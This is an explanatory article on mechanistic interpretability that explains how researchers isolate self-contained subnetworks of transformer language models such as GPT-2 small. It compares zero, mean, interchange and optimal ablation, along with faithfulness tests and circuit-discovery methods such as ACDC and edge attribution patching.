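# Self-contained subnetworks of transformer language models and whether they work when run alone

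## What are the parts of a transformer, and what does it mean to switch one off?

A self-contained subnetwork of a language model is a small part of the trained model that still performs some task when everything else is switched off. The part may consist of individual weights (the numbers that training adjusts), connections between the model's components, or both. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025) call such a part a "sheaf" in *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity*. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of which computations inside a trained network produce its behaviour. Researchers in this field more often look for a circuit, a set of components and connections that is causally important for a task, whether or not it works alone.

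In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, the components all add their results to the same running sum. This makes it unclear what counts as a "part", and "switching off" a part is ambiguous because there are several ways to remove its contribution from the sum.

### Tokens, heads, MLPs and the residual stream

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Each token position has a vector, a list of numbers (768 of them in GPT-2 small, the model used for most of the results discussed here). The vector starts as an embedding that encodes the token and its position, and a stack of blocks then adds to it in turn. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running sum, called the residual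 stream, as a communication channel. Every component reads from the stream and adds its output back, while the stream itself does no processing. After the last block, a matrix converts the vector into one score per vocabulary token, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

Each block contains several attention heads and one MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads move information between positions. A head multiplies the vector at each position by three separate matrices to get three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. For each position, it takes the dot products of the query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and softmax turns these scores into proportions that add up to one. The head then averages the values in those proportions, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds it to the residual stream at the query's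 position. If the query at the end of a sentence has a high score with the key at "Mary", the head moves information about Mary to the position where the model predicts the next word. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found heads in GPT-2 small that do almost exactly this and called them name mover heads.

The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, called neurons, which is typically four times as long as the vector. It then applies a nonlinear function to each neuron and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length. GPT-2 small has 12 blocks with 12 attention heads each, and about 124 million weights.

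A single neuron may do several jobs, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed why in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained tiny networks to represent five input features in two dimensions. The networks kept only the two most important features when all five were common, but stored more than two, as overlapping directions, when each was rare. In this arrangement, called superposition, a layer holds more features than it has neurons, but the features interfere somewhat because one active feature looks like faint activity in others. These results come from toy networks, and their relevance to large ones is partly conjecture. If they carry over, a single weight or neuron can serve several functions at once, and removing individual weights or neurons will not separate those functions cleanly.

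### The model as a sum and as a graph

Take a transformer with one block, two heads h₁ and h₂, and an MLP f. Call the embedding x₀. After the heads have added their outputs, the residual stream holds

x_mid = x₀ + h₁(x₀) + h₂(x₀)

and after the MLP it holds

x₁ = x₀ + h₁(x₀) + h₂(x₀) + f(x₀ + h₁(x₀) + h₂(x₀)).

Yu and colleagues use this example to introduce the computation graph, which represents the model as nodes (heads, MLPs, input and output) and edges (connections from one node's output to another's input). *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) states the rule for getting the edges from the sum. If a function takes a sum as its input, as in f(a + b), there is one edge from a to f and another from b to f. Here the input has an edge to each of the two heads, the input and both heads have edges to the MLP, and all four terms of x₁ have edges to the output, for a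 total of 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 edges.

A deeper model has many more edges, because whatever a component adds stays in the sum and becomes part of every later component's input. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) also separates the query, key and value inputs of each head, so that an earlier component can feed a head's query without feeding its value. GPT-2 small has 11,611 edges without that split and 32,491 with it, usually cited as "about 32,000". The number of edges depends on the number of layers and heads, and not directly on the number of weights. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports about 10,000 edges for Pythia-1b and 81,000 for the smaller Pythia-410m, because the smaller model has more layers and heads.

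For simplicity, these sums leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before each component uses it. In a real model, removing one term therefore also changes the scale of the remaining terms.

### Where to cut

As a made-up example, suppose the residual stream is a single number that starts at x₀ = 2. Head 1 adds 3 and head 2 adds −1, so the MLP receives 4. The MLP doubles any positive input and returns zero for a negative one, so it adds 8 to the stream, and the output is 12.

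The smallest part we can switch off is a single weight, which we set to zero. Suppose head 1 gets its 3 by adding 1 × 2 and 0.5 × 2. If we set the weight 0.5 to zero, the head adds 2 instead of 3, the MLP receives 3 and adds 6, and the output falls to 9. The sum still has all its terms, but head 1's term has changed, and so has everything computed from it.

Cutting a whole node removes its term everywhere. Without head 1, the MLP reads 2 − 1 = 1 and adds 2, so the output is 2 − 1 + 2 = 3.

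Cutting an edge removes a component's term from one destination and leaves it in the others. If we cut the edge from head 1 to the MLP, the MLP again reads 1 and adds 2, but head 1's 3 still reaches the output, which is 2 + 3 − 1 + 2 = 6. If we instead cut the edge from the MLP to the output, the last term disappears and the output is 4. Edge cuts therefore allow a finer description than node cuts, since a head can matter for what it passes to one later component and be irrelevant to the rest.

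Researchers choose what counts as a node. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examined models of roughly one to four billion weights at two levels of detail. The main models had between 234 and 1,188 nodes when the nodes were heads and whole MLPs, and between 229,376 and 350,208 when each MLP neuron was a node.

Researchers record which parts of a model they keep in a mask, a list with a one for each part kept and a zero for each part removed. The small model above has an edge mask with nine entries, and setting all nine to one gives the full model. A weight mask has one entry per weight. Yu and colleagues use both masks together, so they can remove connections as well as individual weights in the components that remain.

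### What to put in the gap

Setting a weight to zero leaves little to argue about. With a node or an edge there is a further decision, because the component downstream still expects a number. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write the contribution that arrives along an edge in a form that makes the decision visible:

z·y + (1 − z)·r

Here y is the value that the earlier component really produced, z is the mask entry and r is a replacement. When z is one, y passes through. When z is zero, the reader gets r. Bhaskar and colleagues take r from an altered prompt, but the formula accommodates other choices:

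- **Zero ablation** sets r to zero.
- **Mean ablation** sets r to the component's average output over a reference set of inputs.
- **Interchange ablation** sets r to the component's output on a different, altered input. Many papers call this resample ablation or activation patching.

Each can be applied to the edge from head 1 to the MLP. In this example, head 1 adds 2 on average over the reference set and −2 on the altered prompt.

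| Value on the edge | MLP reads | MLP adds | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 3 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Zero ablation, 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Mean ablation, 2 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Interchange ablation, −2 | −1 | 0 | 4 |

The same edge is missing in the last three rows, but the outputs are 6, 10 and 4. To interpret a claim that a model "keeps its performance without" some component, readers therefore need to know what replaced that component.

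Zero ablation deletes everything the component supplied, including any constant amount that later components depend on. For this reason, Wang and colleagues consider zero an arbitrary value, and they found that using it gave noisy results. They instead used averages over prompts with three unrelated names, where no name is the natural answer. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) gives an example of such a prompt: "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". Replacing a head's output with its average, or with its value on such a prompt, erases which name the head was copying but keeps the fact that it was copying a name. Researchers disagree about whether a part counts as working alone when the ablated components still supply this kind of information.

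### Three test tasks

Indirect object identification (IOI) is the most heavily studied task. Wang and colleagues built it from 15 sentence templates filled with random names, places and objects. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". Scoring usually compares the probabilities of the two names, so chance is 50%. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small gave the right name the higher probability 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports only 79.7% accuracy for the same model on IOI. A plausible reason is that its scoring required the right name to be more probable than every other token, not just the other name. Wang and colleagues found that the right name's average probability was only 49%, so another word could sometimes be more probable.

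*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) tests grammar with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. One sentence in each pair is acceptable and the other contains a small error. The original test compares the probabilities the model gives to the two whole sentences. Yu and colleagues turn six of the sets, all on agreement, into next-word questions. For example, after "Raymond is selling this", the model should give "sketch" a higher probability than "sketches". Chance is again 50%. Two of the six sets test reflexive pronouns (herself or himself), and four test whether a determiner matches its noun. Both kinds of agreement are easy for a language model. In the original tests, a GPT-2 model scored 99.6% on pronoun agreement and 93.3% on determiner–noun agreement, slightly above individual human raters on both.

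PARAREL tests factual recall. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced it with 328 phrasings for 38 relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. Yu and colleagues keep 12 relations that have a single answer at the end of the sentence, which yields 9,543 prompts like "The capital city of Canada is". They then discard the prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong, since the model has no working function to isolate in those cases. The answer can be any token in the vocabulary, so they put chance accuracy close to 0%.

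That last figure is a low bar. Elazar and colleagues found that always giving the most common answer for a relation, regardless of the subject, scores 23.1% on average. The score would differ on Yu and colleagues' filtered set, but a subnetwork that retained only "the answer is a language, probably English" could still score well above zero on PARAREL. On IOI, always preferring one name would score no better than chance.

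### Scores, and the usual test model

Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the model ranks the right answer above either one named alternative or every other token in the vocabulary. Logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. KL divergence measures how far the subnetwork's probabilities are from the full model's. It is the sum, over all possible next tokens, of the full model's probability times the logarithm of the ratio of the full model's probability to the subnetwork's. It is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

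These measures can give different results. Suppose the full model gives "Mary", the right name, 90% and "John" 10%, while a subnetwork gives them 60% and 40%. Both give the right name the higher probability, so accuracy is the same, but the logit difference falls from 2.2 to 0.4, and the KL divergence is 0.23. A subnetwork with perfect accuracy may therefore be a rather poor copy of the full model. For comparison, Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small on IOI, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

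GPT-2 small dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards, but it remains the usual test model, largely because it is convenient. Yu and colleagues chose it because it was the only model that the original code of every competing method supported, and Chen and colleagues give the same reason a year later. It is also small enough to search by testing edges one at a time. It has about 32,000 edges, while Bhaskar and colleagues count 3.88 million in CodeLlama-13B, a model with 13 billion weights. Wang and colleagues had also already mapped an IOI circuit in GPT-2 small by hand, so later methods could compare their results with it. These reasons don't make GPT-2 small representative of larger models, so a result found only in GPT-2 small may not hold for them.

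## When does part of a model count as self-contained?

Most papers that isolate part of a language model call that part a circuit, but they use the word in different ways, and few mean something that could run without the rest of the model. Yu and colleagues survey the uses and quote the researcher Neel Nanda, who calls "circuit" "a fairly fuzzy and poorly defined term". They define their own term, "sheaf", more strictly. Whether a part meets that definition depends heavily on what replaces the components that researchers remove, and researchers disagree about what the replacement should be.

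### Four meanings of "circuit"

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) introduced the idea of a circuit for image models. It treats features, which are directions in the space of neuron activations, as the basic units of a network, and defines a circuit as a set of features and the weights that connect them.

Elhage and colleagues used the word "circuit" for parts of a single attention head. The QK circuit consists of the head's query and key matrices, which determine where it attends. The OV circuit consists of its value and output matrices, which determine what it writes. Every head has both circuits whatever the model is doing, so a circuit in this sense is not specific to a task.

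Wang and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the model that is responsible for some behaviour. Their circuit for IOI, the task of choosing between "Mary" and "John", consists of 26 attention heads. They left the MLPs, embeddings and layer normalisation in place when they tested it. In a side experiment, they knocked out the MLPs one at a time, and the model still did well unless they removed the first. When they knocked out all the later MLPs together, the model could no longer do the task. The 26 heads therefore perform IOI with the help of all the MLPs in GPT-2 small, so 26 heads is not the size of a part that works alone.

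Conmy and colleagues selected edges, the connections between heads and MLPs, instead of whole heads. Their circuit is the set of edges whose removal changes the output by more than a threshold. These edges are important, but they may not be able to do the task without the others.

A list of edges also cannot be run by itself, as Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) point out in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. The list doesn't specify what should replace the inputs that the cut edges carried.

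### The definition and its three tests

Yu and colleagues define a self-contained subnetwork as one that can perform its task when everything outside it is replaced with zeros. They argue that, for nearly all purposes, "circuits are not worth discovering if they cannot operate by themselves".

Formally, let m be a mask over the model's weights and edges, and let M(m) be the model with every weight, and every contribution along an edge, multiplied by its mask entry. Its complement, M(1 − m), swaps the zeros and ones, so it keeps exactly what the subnetwork leaves out. With acc for accuracy on the task's prompts, a good subnetwork should pass three tests:

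- **Fidelity:** acc(M(m)) is close to acc(M), the accuracy of the full model. The KL divergence between their outputs should also be small.
- **Completeness:** acc(M(1 − m)) is close to chance.
- **Density:** the share of ones in the mask is small, both among the weights and among the edges.

None of the three tests has an agreed cutoff. Without the density test, the full model would count as self-contained, because it matches itself perfectly and its complement is empty.

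Weight density is the percentage of maskable weights that a subnetwork keeps. *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, left the input embedding and the final matrix that produces the logits outside the mask. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens with 768 numbers each, so its token embedding table alone holds nearly 39 million of its 124 million weights. A subnetwork with a weight density of 2% therefore contains 2% of the maskable weights plus the whole token embedding table.

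The same preprint defends accuracy as the main measure of fidelity. Wang and colleagues compared average logit differences, which a few extreme prompts can distort. Conmy and colleagues used the KL divergence over the whole vocabulary, which penalises a subnetwork for losing abilities unrelated to the task. Both complaints are fair, but accuracy on IOI compares only the two names, so a subnetwork could score 100% while giving "the" a higher probability than either name.

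### Necessary, sufficient, or both

Fidelity tests whether a part is sufficient for the task, and completeness tests whether it is necessary. A part can pass either test and fail the other. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that runs two identical circuits but needs only one, so each circuit is sufficient but not necessary. The same example, with some detail added, also covers the other cases.

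Suppose a model does IOI with four components. Finder 1 locates the name that appears only once, and copier 1 writes that name to the output. Finder 2 and copier 2 do the same independently. A copier without its finder picks one of the two names at random, and a finder without its copier has no effect on the output. The model is right whenever at least one pair is intact.

| Part kept | Accuracy alone | Accuracy of complement | Density |
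|---|---|---|---|
| Finder 1, copier 1 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Finder 1, finder 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Finder 1, copier 1, finder 2 | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| All four | 100% | 50% | 100% |

The first pair is sufficient but not necessary, since the model does equally well without it. Removing the two finders drops the model to chance, so they are necessary, but they are not sufficient because they can do nothing by themselves. Ranking components by how much their removal hurts the model may select a set like the two finders. Yu and colleagues report something similar for edges in a real model on IOI, where those that earlier search methods marked as important scored near chance when run alone.

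The third row is more troubling because that part passes both tests yet contains only half of the second mechanism. It passes the completeness test because removing one step of the mechanism is enough to disable it. A search that rewards low density favors this kind of solution, since one step uses fewer components than the whole mechanism.

The original completeness criterion of Wang and colleagues would catch it. They write F for the average logit difference and require, for every subset K of the circuit C, that

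|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

be small. In words, the circuit and the full model should react in the same way to the same damage. Take K to be finder 1 and copier 1. What remains of the third row's part is finder 2, which fails, while the full model still has its second pair and succeeds. The difference is large, so the part is incomplete. The completeness test of Yu and colleagues corresponds to a single choice of K, the one in which K is the whole circuit.

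The stricter criterion is hard to check fully, however, because even 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues could only sample them. Their circuit looked complete when they removed random subsets or whole groups of similar heads. When they searched deliberately for bad cases, they found subsets with a difference of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the full model's logit difference. In their preprint, Yu and colleagues say they test only the complement because the full criterion is intractable and random samples are an unreliable substitute. That choice is reasonable, but it makes "complete" a weaker claim in their work than in Wang and colleagues' 2022 paper.

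A low score for the complement can also have a dull explanation. Removing almost anything from a network does some harm, and some components are needed for every task. Li and Subramani allow for the general harm by comparing each removal with the removal of a random set of the same size and the same mix of heads and MLPs, drawn from outside the circuit:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the full model

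If a model scores 90% intact, 80% without the random set and 30% without the circuit, the circuit's necessity is (80 − 30)/90, or 0.56. The control shows that the circuit matters more than an average set of components, but not that it matters only for this task.

### Can the part run by itself?

The definition above sets the missing activations to zero, whereas most circuit research has replaced them with averages or with values from another prompt. The choice affects whether the part counts as self-contained.

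A subnetwork is not self-contained under interchange ablation, because the replacement values come from running the full model on an altered prompt. Each new prompt therefore requires another run of the whole model, including the components the ablation is meant to switch off.

Mean ablation needs much less, because an average over a reference set does not change from prompt to prompt and the researcher can compute it once. The averages that replace a component's missing edges add up to one constant vector, which can be added to the component's input as a bias. GPT-2 small has 445 places where a component or the output reads the residual stream, counting each head's query, key and value inputs separately. Each bias has 768 numbers, so together they have about 342,000, or 0.3% of the model's size. The subnetwork would then run without the rest of the model, but the added biases mean that it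 is no longer strictly a subset of the original weights and connections.

This works only if the averages are constant. Wang and colleagues computed a separate average for each combination of sentence template and token position, so that the grammatical role of the position stayed fixed. Running their circuit on a new sentence therefore requires knowing which template it came from, which is information from outside the circuit.

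Zero ablation needs no second run and no stored values. It is the only one of the three methods that leaves a pure subset of the trained model, which is the best argument for building it into the definition. Chen and colleagues (2026) follow the same convention, although their subnetworks consist only of edges and leave the weights unchanged.

### Do averages leak the answer?

Yu and colleagues also object that averages and swapped values bring in information unnoticed. To support this, their 2024 preprint describes running GPT-2 small on original prompts and on versions without the key words that determine the answer. For each edge, they measured the cosine similarity between the vector that normally travels along it and the vector that would replace it. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. As a baseline, they used values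 from a completely different sentence.

| Task | Mean | Interchange | Unrelated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical agreement | 0.878 | 0.907 | 0.582 |
| IOI | 0.943 | 0.996 | 0.597 |
| Factual recall (PARAREL) | 0.951 | 0.960 | 0.556 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that replaced components may still carry a lot of task-related information, and that tests using such replacements are too lenient.

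The numbers alone do not establish this. Suppose an edge carries the vector (10, 1) when the answer is "Mary" and (10, −1) when it is "John". Their average, (10, 0), has a cosine similarity of 0.995 to either vector but contains no information about which name is right. Swapping one vector for the other gives a similarity of 0.98, even though the replacement encodes the wrong name. Most of a vector's length can come from components that are the same for every prompt. The baseline in the table suggests that much of it does, since even unrelated sentences reach almost 0.6.

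An average that is the same for every prompt can't carry information that varies between prompts and determines the answer, such as which name appeared twice. If every edge into the output carried such an average, the model would give the same output for every prompt and score 50% on a balanced IOI set. But averages do supply information common to the whole task, such as the fact that a name comes next, so Yu and colleagues are right that a part tested with averages doesn't have to compute that information itself.

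How much that matters depends on the task. On IOI, knowing that a name comes next does not help to choose between two names, although it may keep later components working. On PARAREL, Yu and colleagues look for a separate subnetwork for each relation, so an average over prompts about people's native languages could easily favour a common language, which is enough to get some answers right.

Interchange ablation can also pass on information of the first kind, since its replacement values come from a prompt built to resemble the real one. If the altered prompt changes only the second "John", for example, the removed heads still supply both candidate names. The similarity of 0.996 is compatible with such a leak but does not measure it. Replacing every edge and checking whether the model still beats chance would test for it more directly.

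### The case against zeros

Wang and colleagues avoided zeros because later components may depend on the constant amounts that a zero removes. A broader objection is that zeros push the model too far from any state it could actually reach. Yu and colleagues' preprint attributes this objection to Wang and colleagues, Conmy and colleagues, and Chan and colleagues, who developed a testing method called causal scrubbing in 2022. If a part fails when the model is in an unreachable state, the failure may reveal little about what the part does in ordinary use.

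Yu and colleagues reply that Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zero ablation because of a weakness in their circuit, not in the method. This is partly convincing, because Yu and colleagues found subnetworks that do IOI with everything else set to zero. But their search tested masks under zero ablation, so it could have picked weights that happen to work in that unusual state. Success under zero ablation therefore shows that the subnetwork can do the task, but not whether the full model does it in the same way.

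The choice of replacement values may hardly matter for some questions. Li and Subramani repeated their 2026 experiments with averages instead of zeros and reached the same conclusions. But they were removing circuits from models and leaving most components running. Isolating a subnetwork means replacing nearly all of the components, so the replacement values make up much more of the remaining components' input.

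### A constant chosen to do the least harm

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) gives a third answer, distinguishing two ways that replacing a component can hurt performance. Deletion removes information about the prompt that the model needed. Spoofing inserts misleading information, so that the model treats the prompt as a different one or ends up in a state that no training text produced. Only the harm from deletion shows what the component contributed. In these terms, critics of zero ablation worry about spoofing, while Yu and colleagues worry that averages and swaps delete too little.

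Li and Janson call an ablation total if the replacement is statistically independent of the prompt. Zeros and averages qualify, and so does a value from a randomly drawn prompt. A value from an altered copy of the same prompt does not, because it can still reveal something about the original. Among total ablations they look for the least harmful. If the component is A, the model's output with A fixed at the value a is M(x, a), and L measures the distance from the full model's output, the optimal constant is

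a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x)) over the task's prompts.

No other total ablation does less damage on average than the optimal constant. If a replacement is drawn at random, independently of the prompt, its expected loss is the average of the losses its possible values would cause as constants, and that average cannot be lower than the smallest of those losses. The optimal constant carries no more information about the prompt than zeros or means do, so any extra damage from zeros or means must be spoofing.

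Li and Janson find the optimal constant by starting from the mean and adjusting it by gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that also trains the model. They measured the loss from removing single heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small on IOI. For the median component, the optimal constant caused 11.1% as much loss as a zero and 33% as much as the mean, so most of the loss from zeroing a typical component was avoidable. They also compared the best circuits they could find with 1,000 edges. Loss was 32% lower with optimal constants than with values from altered prompts, and 62% lower than with means.

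This is good evidence that zeros exaggerate the importance of individual components, but it does not settle what should count as self-contained. A part with optimal constants can run alone because the constants are fixed, but they were trained on the task, and the original model need never have produced them. They cannot distinguish "Mary" from "John", but they can put the remaining components in the most favourable state for doing so. On a task like PARAREL, minimising the loss would even push them towards values that favour common answers. Li and Janson ask how well the model could have done without a component, whereas Yu and colleagues ask whether a part of the model, exactly as training left it, already does the task.

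### How much the scores move

Miller and colleagues showed in 2024 how much such decisions can change a result. They compared seven earlier studies of circuits and found that no two had used the same procedure. They then retested Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit, which had recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference in the original test, under several variations. Scores fell when the test used values from altered prompts instead of averages, and when it replaced heads at every token position instead of only at the positions outside the circuit. Scores rose substantially when the test cut edges instead of whole heads, and some combinations gave scores above 100% or below zero.

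Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences across prompts before calculating the percentage. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives much higher scores, partly because the percentages for a few prompts are in the tens of thousands. The circuit matched the model on average but was far from it on many individual prompts.

A toy case in the same paper suggests that no single procedure is the correct one. It uses Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a small transformer, so researchers know exactly what the model does. One such model reports what proportion of the characters so far are x's. One of its attention heads needs information about token positions, which it receives through an edge from the input. Positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing the edge's value with one from another prompt preserves this information, and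 the edge can be removed. Replacing the value with zero destroys the information, so the edge must stay. The two procedures therefore give different circuits, both of them correct.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation helps to define the task. They advise using zeros if the IOI circuit should include the components that determine that a name comes next, and averages if that is taken as given. Zeros remove the rest of the model's contribution to predicting a name, but if the score compares only "Mary" with "John", the circuit can pass without predicting that a name comes next.

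### Putting the tests on a statistical footing

Shi and colleagues tried to replace "close to" and "near chance" with formal hypothesis tests. Their three strict tests parallel the criteria above:

- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outscore the full model as the reverse. They allow a deviation of 0.1 from one half.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the score of what remains should be statistically independent of the full model's score.
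- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a randomly added path, which presumably does nothing.

They applied these to two Tracr programs and to four circuits that other researchers had found by hand in trained models. The circuits' tasks were IOI, greater-than (completing "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year), induction (continuing a repeated sequence) and docstring (predicting the next variable name in a Python function's documentation).

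| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits that fail every test are the only ones from GPT-2 small. The induction and docstring circuits come from even smaller toy transformers. These 2024 results cover circuits found by hand in 2022 and 2023, so they do not carry over to newer methods or larger models.

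Failing the equivalence test is also weaker evidence against a circuit than it seems. The test measures how often the circuit scores higher than the full model, so a circuit that always scores slightly lower fails, while one with wildly different scores can pass if it scores higher half the time. On a less strict test, the IOI and greater-than circuits reproduced the model better than random subgraphs containing 90% of the model's edges, so they were clearly not arbitrary. They were larger than necessary, though, since Shi and colleagues could delete about 20% of the edges from the IOI circuit and about half from the greater-than circuit with little loss.

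In their experiments with values from altered prompts, replacing everything in the model did less harm on IOI and greater-than than replacing only the circuit. This did not happen when the replacement values were zeros. A plausible explanation is that a model with every value replaced behaves as it would on the altered prompt, where it has no strong preference between the original names. If only the circuit is replaced, components that work against the right answer keep running on the real prompt. Wang and colleagues found such heads in GPT-2 small, and these could push the score below neutral once the circuit no longer counteracts them. A complement can therefore do badly under interchange ablation for reasons largely unrelated to how much of the mechanism the circuit contains.

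## How are self-contained subnetworks found?

Researchers find a self-contained subnetwork by choosing a mask that marks each weight or edge with a one to keep it or a zero to remove it. Some methods remove edges one at a time and check the output each time. Others estimate the importance of every edge at once and keep the highest-scoring ones. A third group freezes the model's weights and trains the mask. Only trained masks have reliably produced subnetworks that do their task with everything else set to zero.

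### Why nobody can try every subnetwork

GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so there are 2^32,491 possible edge masks, a number with 9,781 digits. Even if we knew that the right subnetwork had exactly 650 edges, or 2% of the total, more than 10^1,300 candidates would remain, and testing each one means running the model on a set of prompts. There are even more possible weight masks, since the model has about 85 million weights outside its token embedding table.

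In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that no efficient algorithm can find such subnetworks in general, unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect. The huge number of candidates is not enough to explain this difficulty, since route-planning software finds the shortest way through a city without trying every route. They studied multilayer perceptrons, with single neurons as the parts. They call a set of neurons a "sufficient circuit" if it gives the same output as the whole network when run alone, which is close to a self-contained subnetwork. The basic problem is to find a sufficient circuit of at most u neurons for a given network and input.

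This problem is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed circuit quickly by running it, but a fast method that always found one would also solve many other problems for which no fast method is known. If the circuit must match the network on every possible input, the problem belongs to an even harder class, because checking a proposed circuit may then require going through all the inputs. The problem remains hard even when the search is restricted to shallow networks or very small circuits. No fast method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one.

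Adolfi and colleagues found an easier version of the problem, which can be solved by deleting neurons one by one until the output changes, then putting the last one back. The resulting circuit works and contains at least one neuron it can't work without, but any number of the others may be useless. The researchers argue that some existing search methods solve roughly this easier problem, which would explain why those methods often return circuits that are larger than necessary.

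These are worst-case results about multilayer perceptrons, so they do not show that finding an IOI subnetwork in GPT-2 small is hard. Trained networks may also have structure that makes the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. A search may well find a small subnetwork that works, but it cannot show that no smaller one exists, so any density that researchers report is an upper bound on the smallest possible density.

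### Removing edges one at a time

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), the method of Conmy and colleagues, is a greedy search that decides whether to keep each edge, one at a time, and never revisits a decision.

1. Run the model on the altered prompts and store all the activations.
2. Start with the full graph and go through its nodes from the output back to the input.
3. At each node, take one incoming edge and replace its value with the stored one. Edges removed earlier stay removed.
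4. Measure the KL divergence from the full model. If it has risen by less than a chosen threshold, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise, restore it.
5. Repeat until every edge has had its turn.

On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges, and all 68 belonged to the circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand. But ACDC has to run the model again for each edge.

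The threshold also limits the damage from each removal, but not the total damage. With a threshold of 0.0001 and 32,000 removals, the divergence could in principle reach 3.2. For comparison, Bhaskar and colleagues put the divergence at 0.69 for a random choice between the two names in IOI, and ACDC's sparsest IOI circuits had a higher divergence than that.

The subnetwork ACDC finds can also depend on the order in which it tests parts of the model. In the made-up model described earlier, either of two finder–copier pairs can do IOI alone. ACDC removes whichever pair it tests first, because the other still gives the right answer, and then has to keep the second. Conmy and colleagues noticed that order had an effect in one of their own experiments.

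### Scoring every edge at once

Edge attribution patching, or EAP, replaces these thousands of runs with an estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), who introduced it in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, start from some measure of performance L, such as the logit difference. If an edge carries e on the original prompt and e′ on the altered one, then swapping e for e′ changes L by approximately

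(e′ − e) · ∂L/∂e

which is the change in the edge's value times the slope of L with respect to that value. A run on the original prompt gives e for every edge, and a run on the altered prompt gives e′. One backward pass, the calculation that training uses to obtain gradients, gives all the slopes. EAP averages the size of this score over many pairs of prompts, ranks the edges and keeps the top k.

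The estimate can be wrong, as it is in the one-number model used earlier. Head 1 sent 3 to the MLP on the original prompt and −2 on the altered one, and the MLP doubled any positive input. The slope is 2, so the estimated change is −5 × 2 = −10. The real change was −8, from 12 to 4, because the MLP's output stops falling once its input drops below zero. Syed and colleagues also found overestimates in a small model that completes docstrings. The estimated effects were about twice as large as the real ones and only weakly related to them (R² = 0.27, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation).

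A later version by Hanna and colleagues, mentioned in the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), integrates the gradient over the whole change instead of using the slope at a single point. In the example, the slope is 2 for the first four fifths of the way from 3 to −2 and zero for the rest, so the average slope is 1.6. Multiplying this by the change of −5 gives exactly −8.

EAP also can't use the KL divergence from the full model as its measure. When nothing has changed, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so every slope is zero and all edges would get the same score.

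Although EAP relies on rough estimates, its circuits matched those that researchers had found by hand more closely than ACDC's did on two of three tasks. This is only weak evidence that EAP's circuits work, since a circuit can include most of the expected edges and still lack an essential one.

### Why the most important edges may not work together

Yu and colleagues found that the edges ACDC and EAP mark as important on IOI can fail when run alone. There are several possible reasons for this, based on how these methods measure importance.

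EAP can fail when parts of a model are redundant. In the model with two finder–copier pairs, damaging either pair alone leaves the answer correct. Suppose the pairs contribute a and b to the evidence for the right name, each contributes 1, and a total of 1 is enough. The output is then the smaller of 1 and a + b, and its slope with respect to either contribution is zero. EAP therefore gives both pairs a score of zero and can drop both. ACDC avoids this mistake because it tests the second pair after removing the first.

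EAP can also give too low a score to edges that matter mainly in combination. In *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) give the example of the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit. These heads stop the name mover heads from copying the repeated name. The circuit needs them, but their individual EAP scores are low, so EAP drops some of them when it keeps only a few edges.

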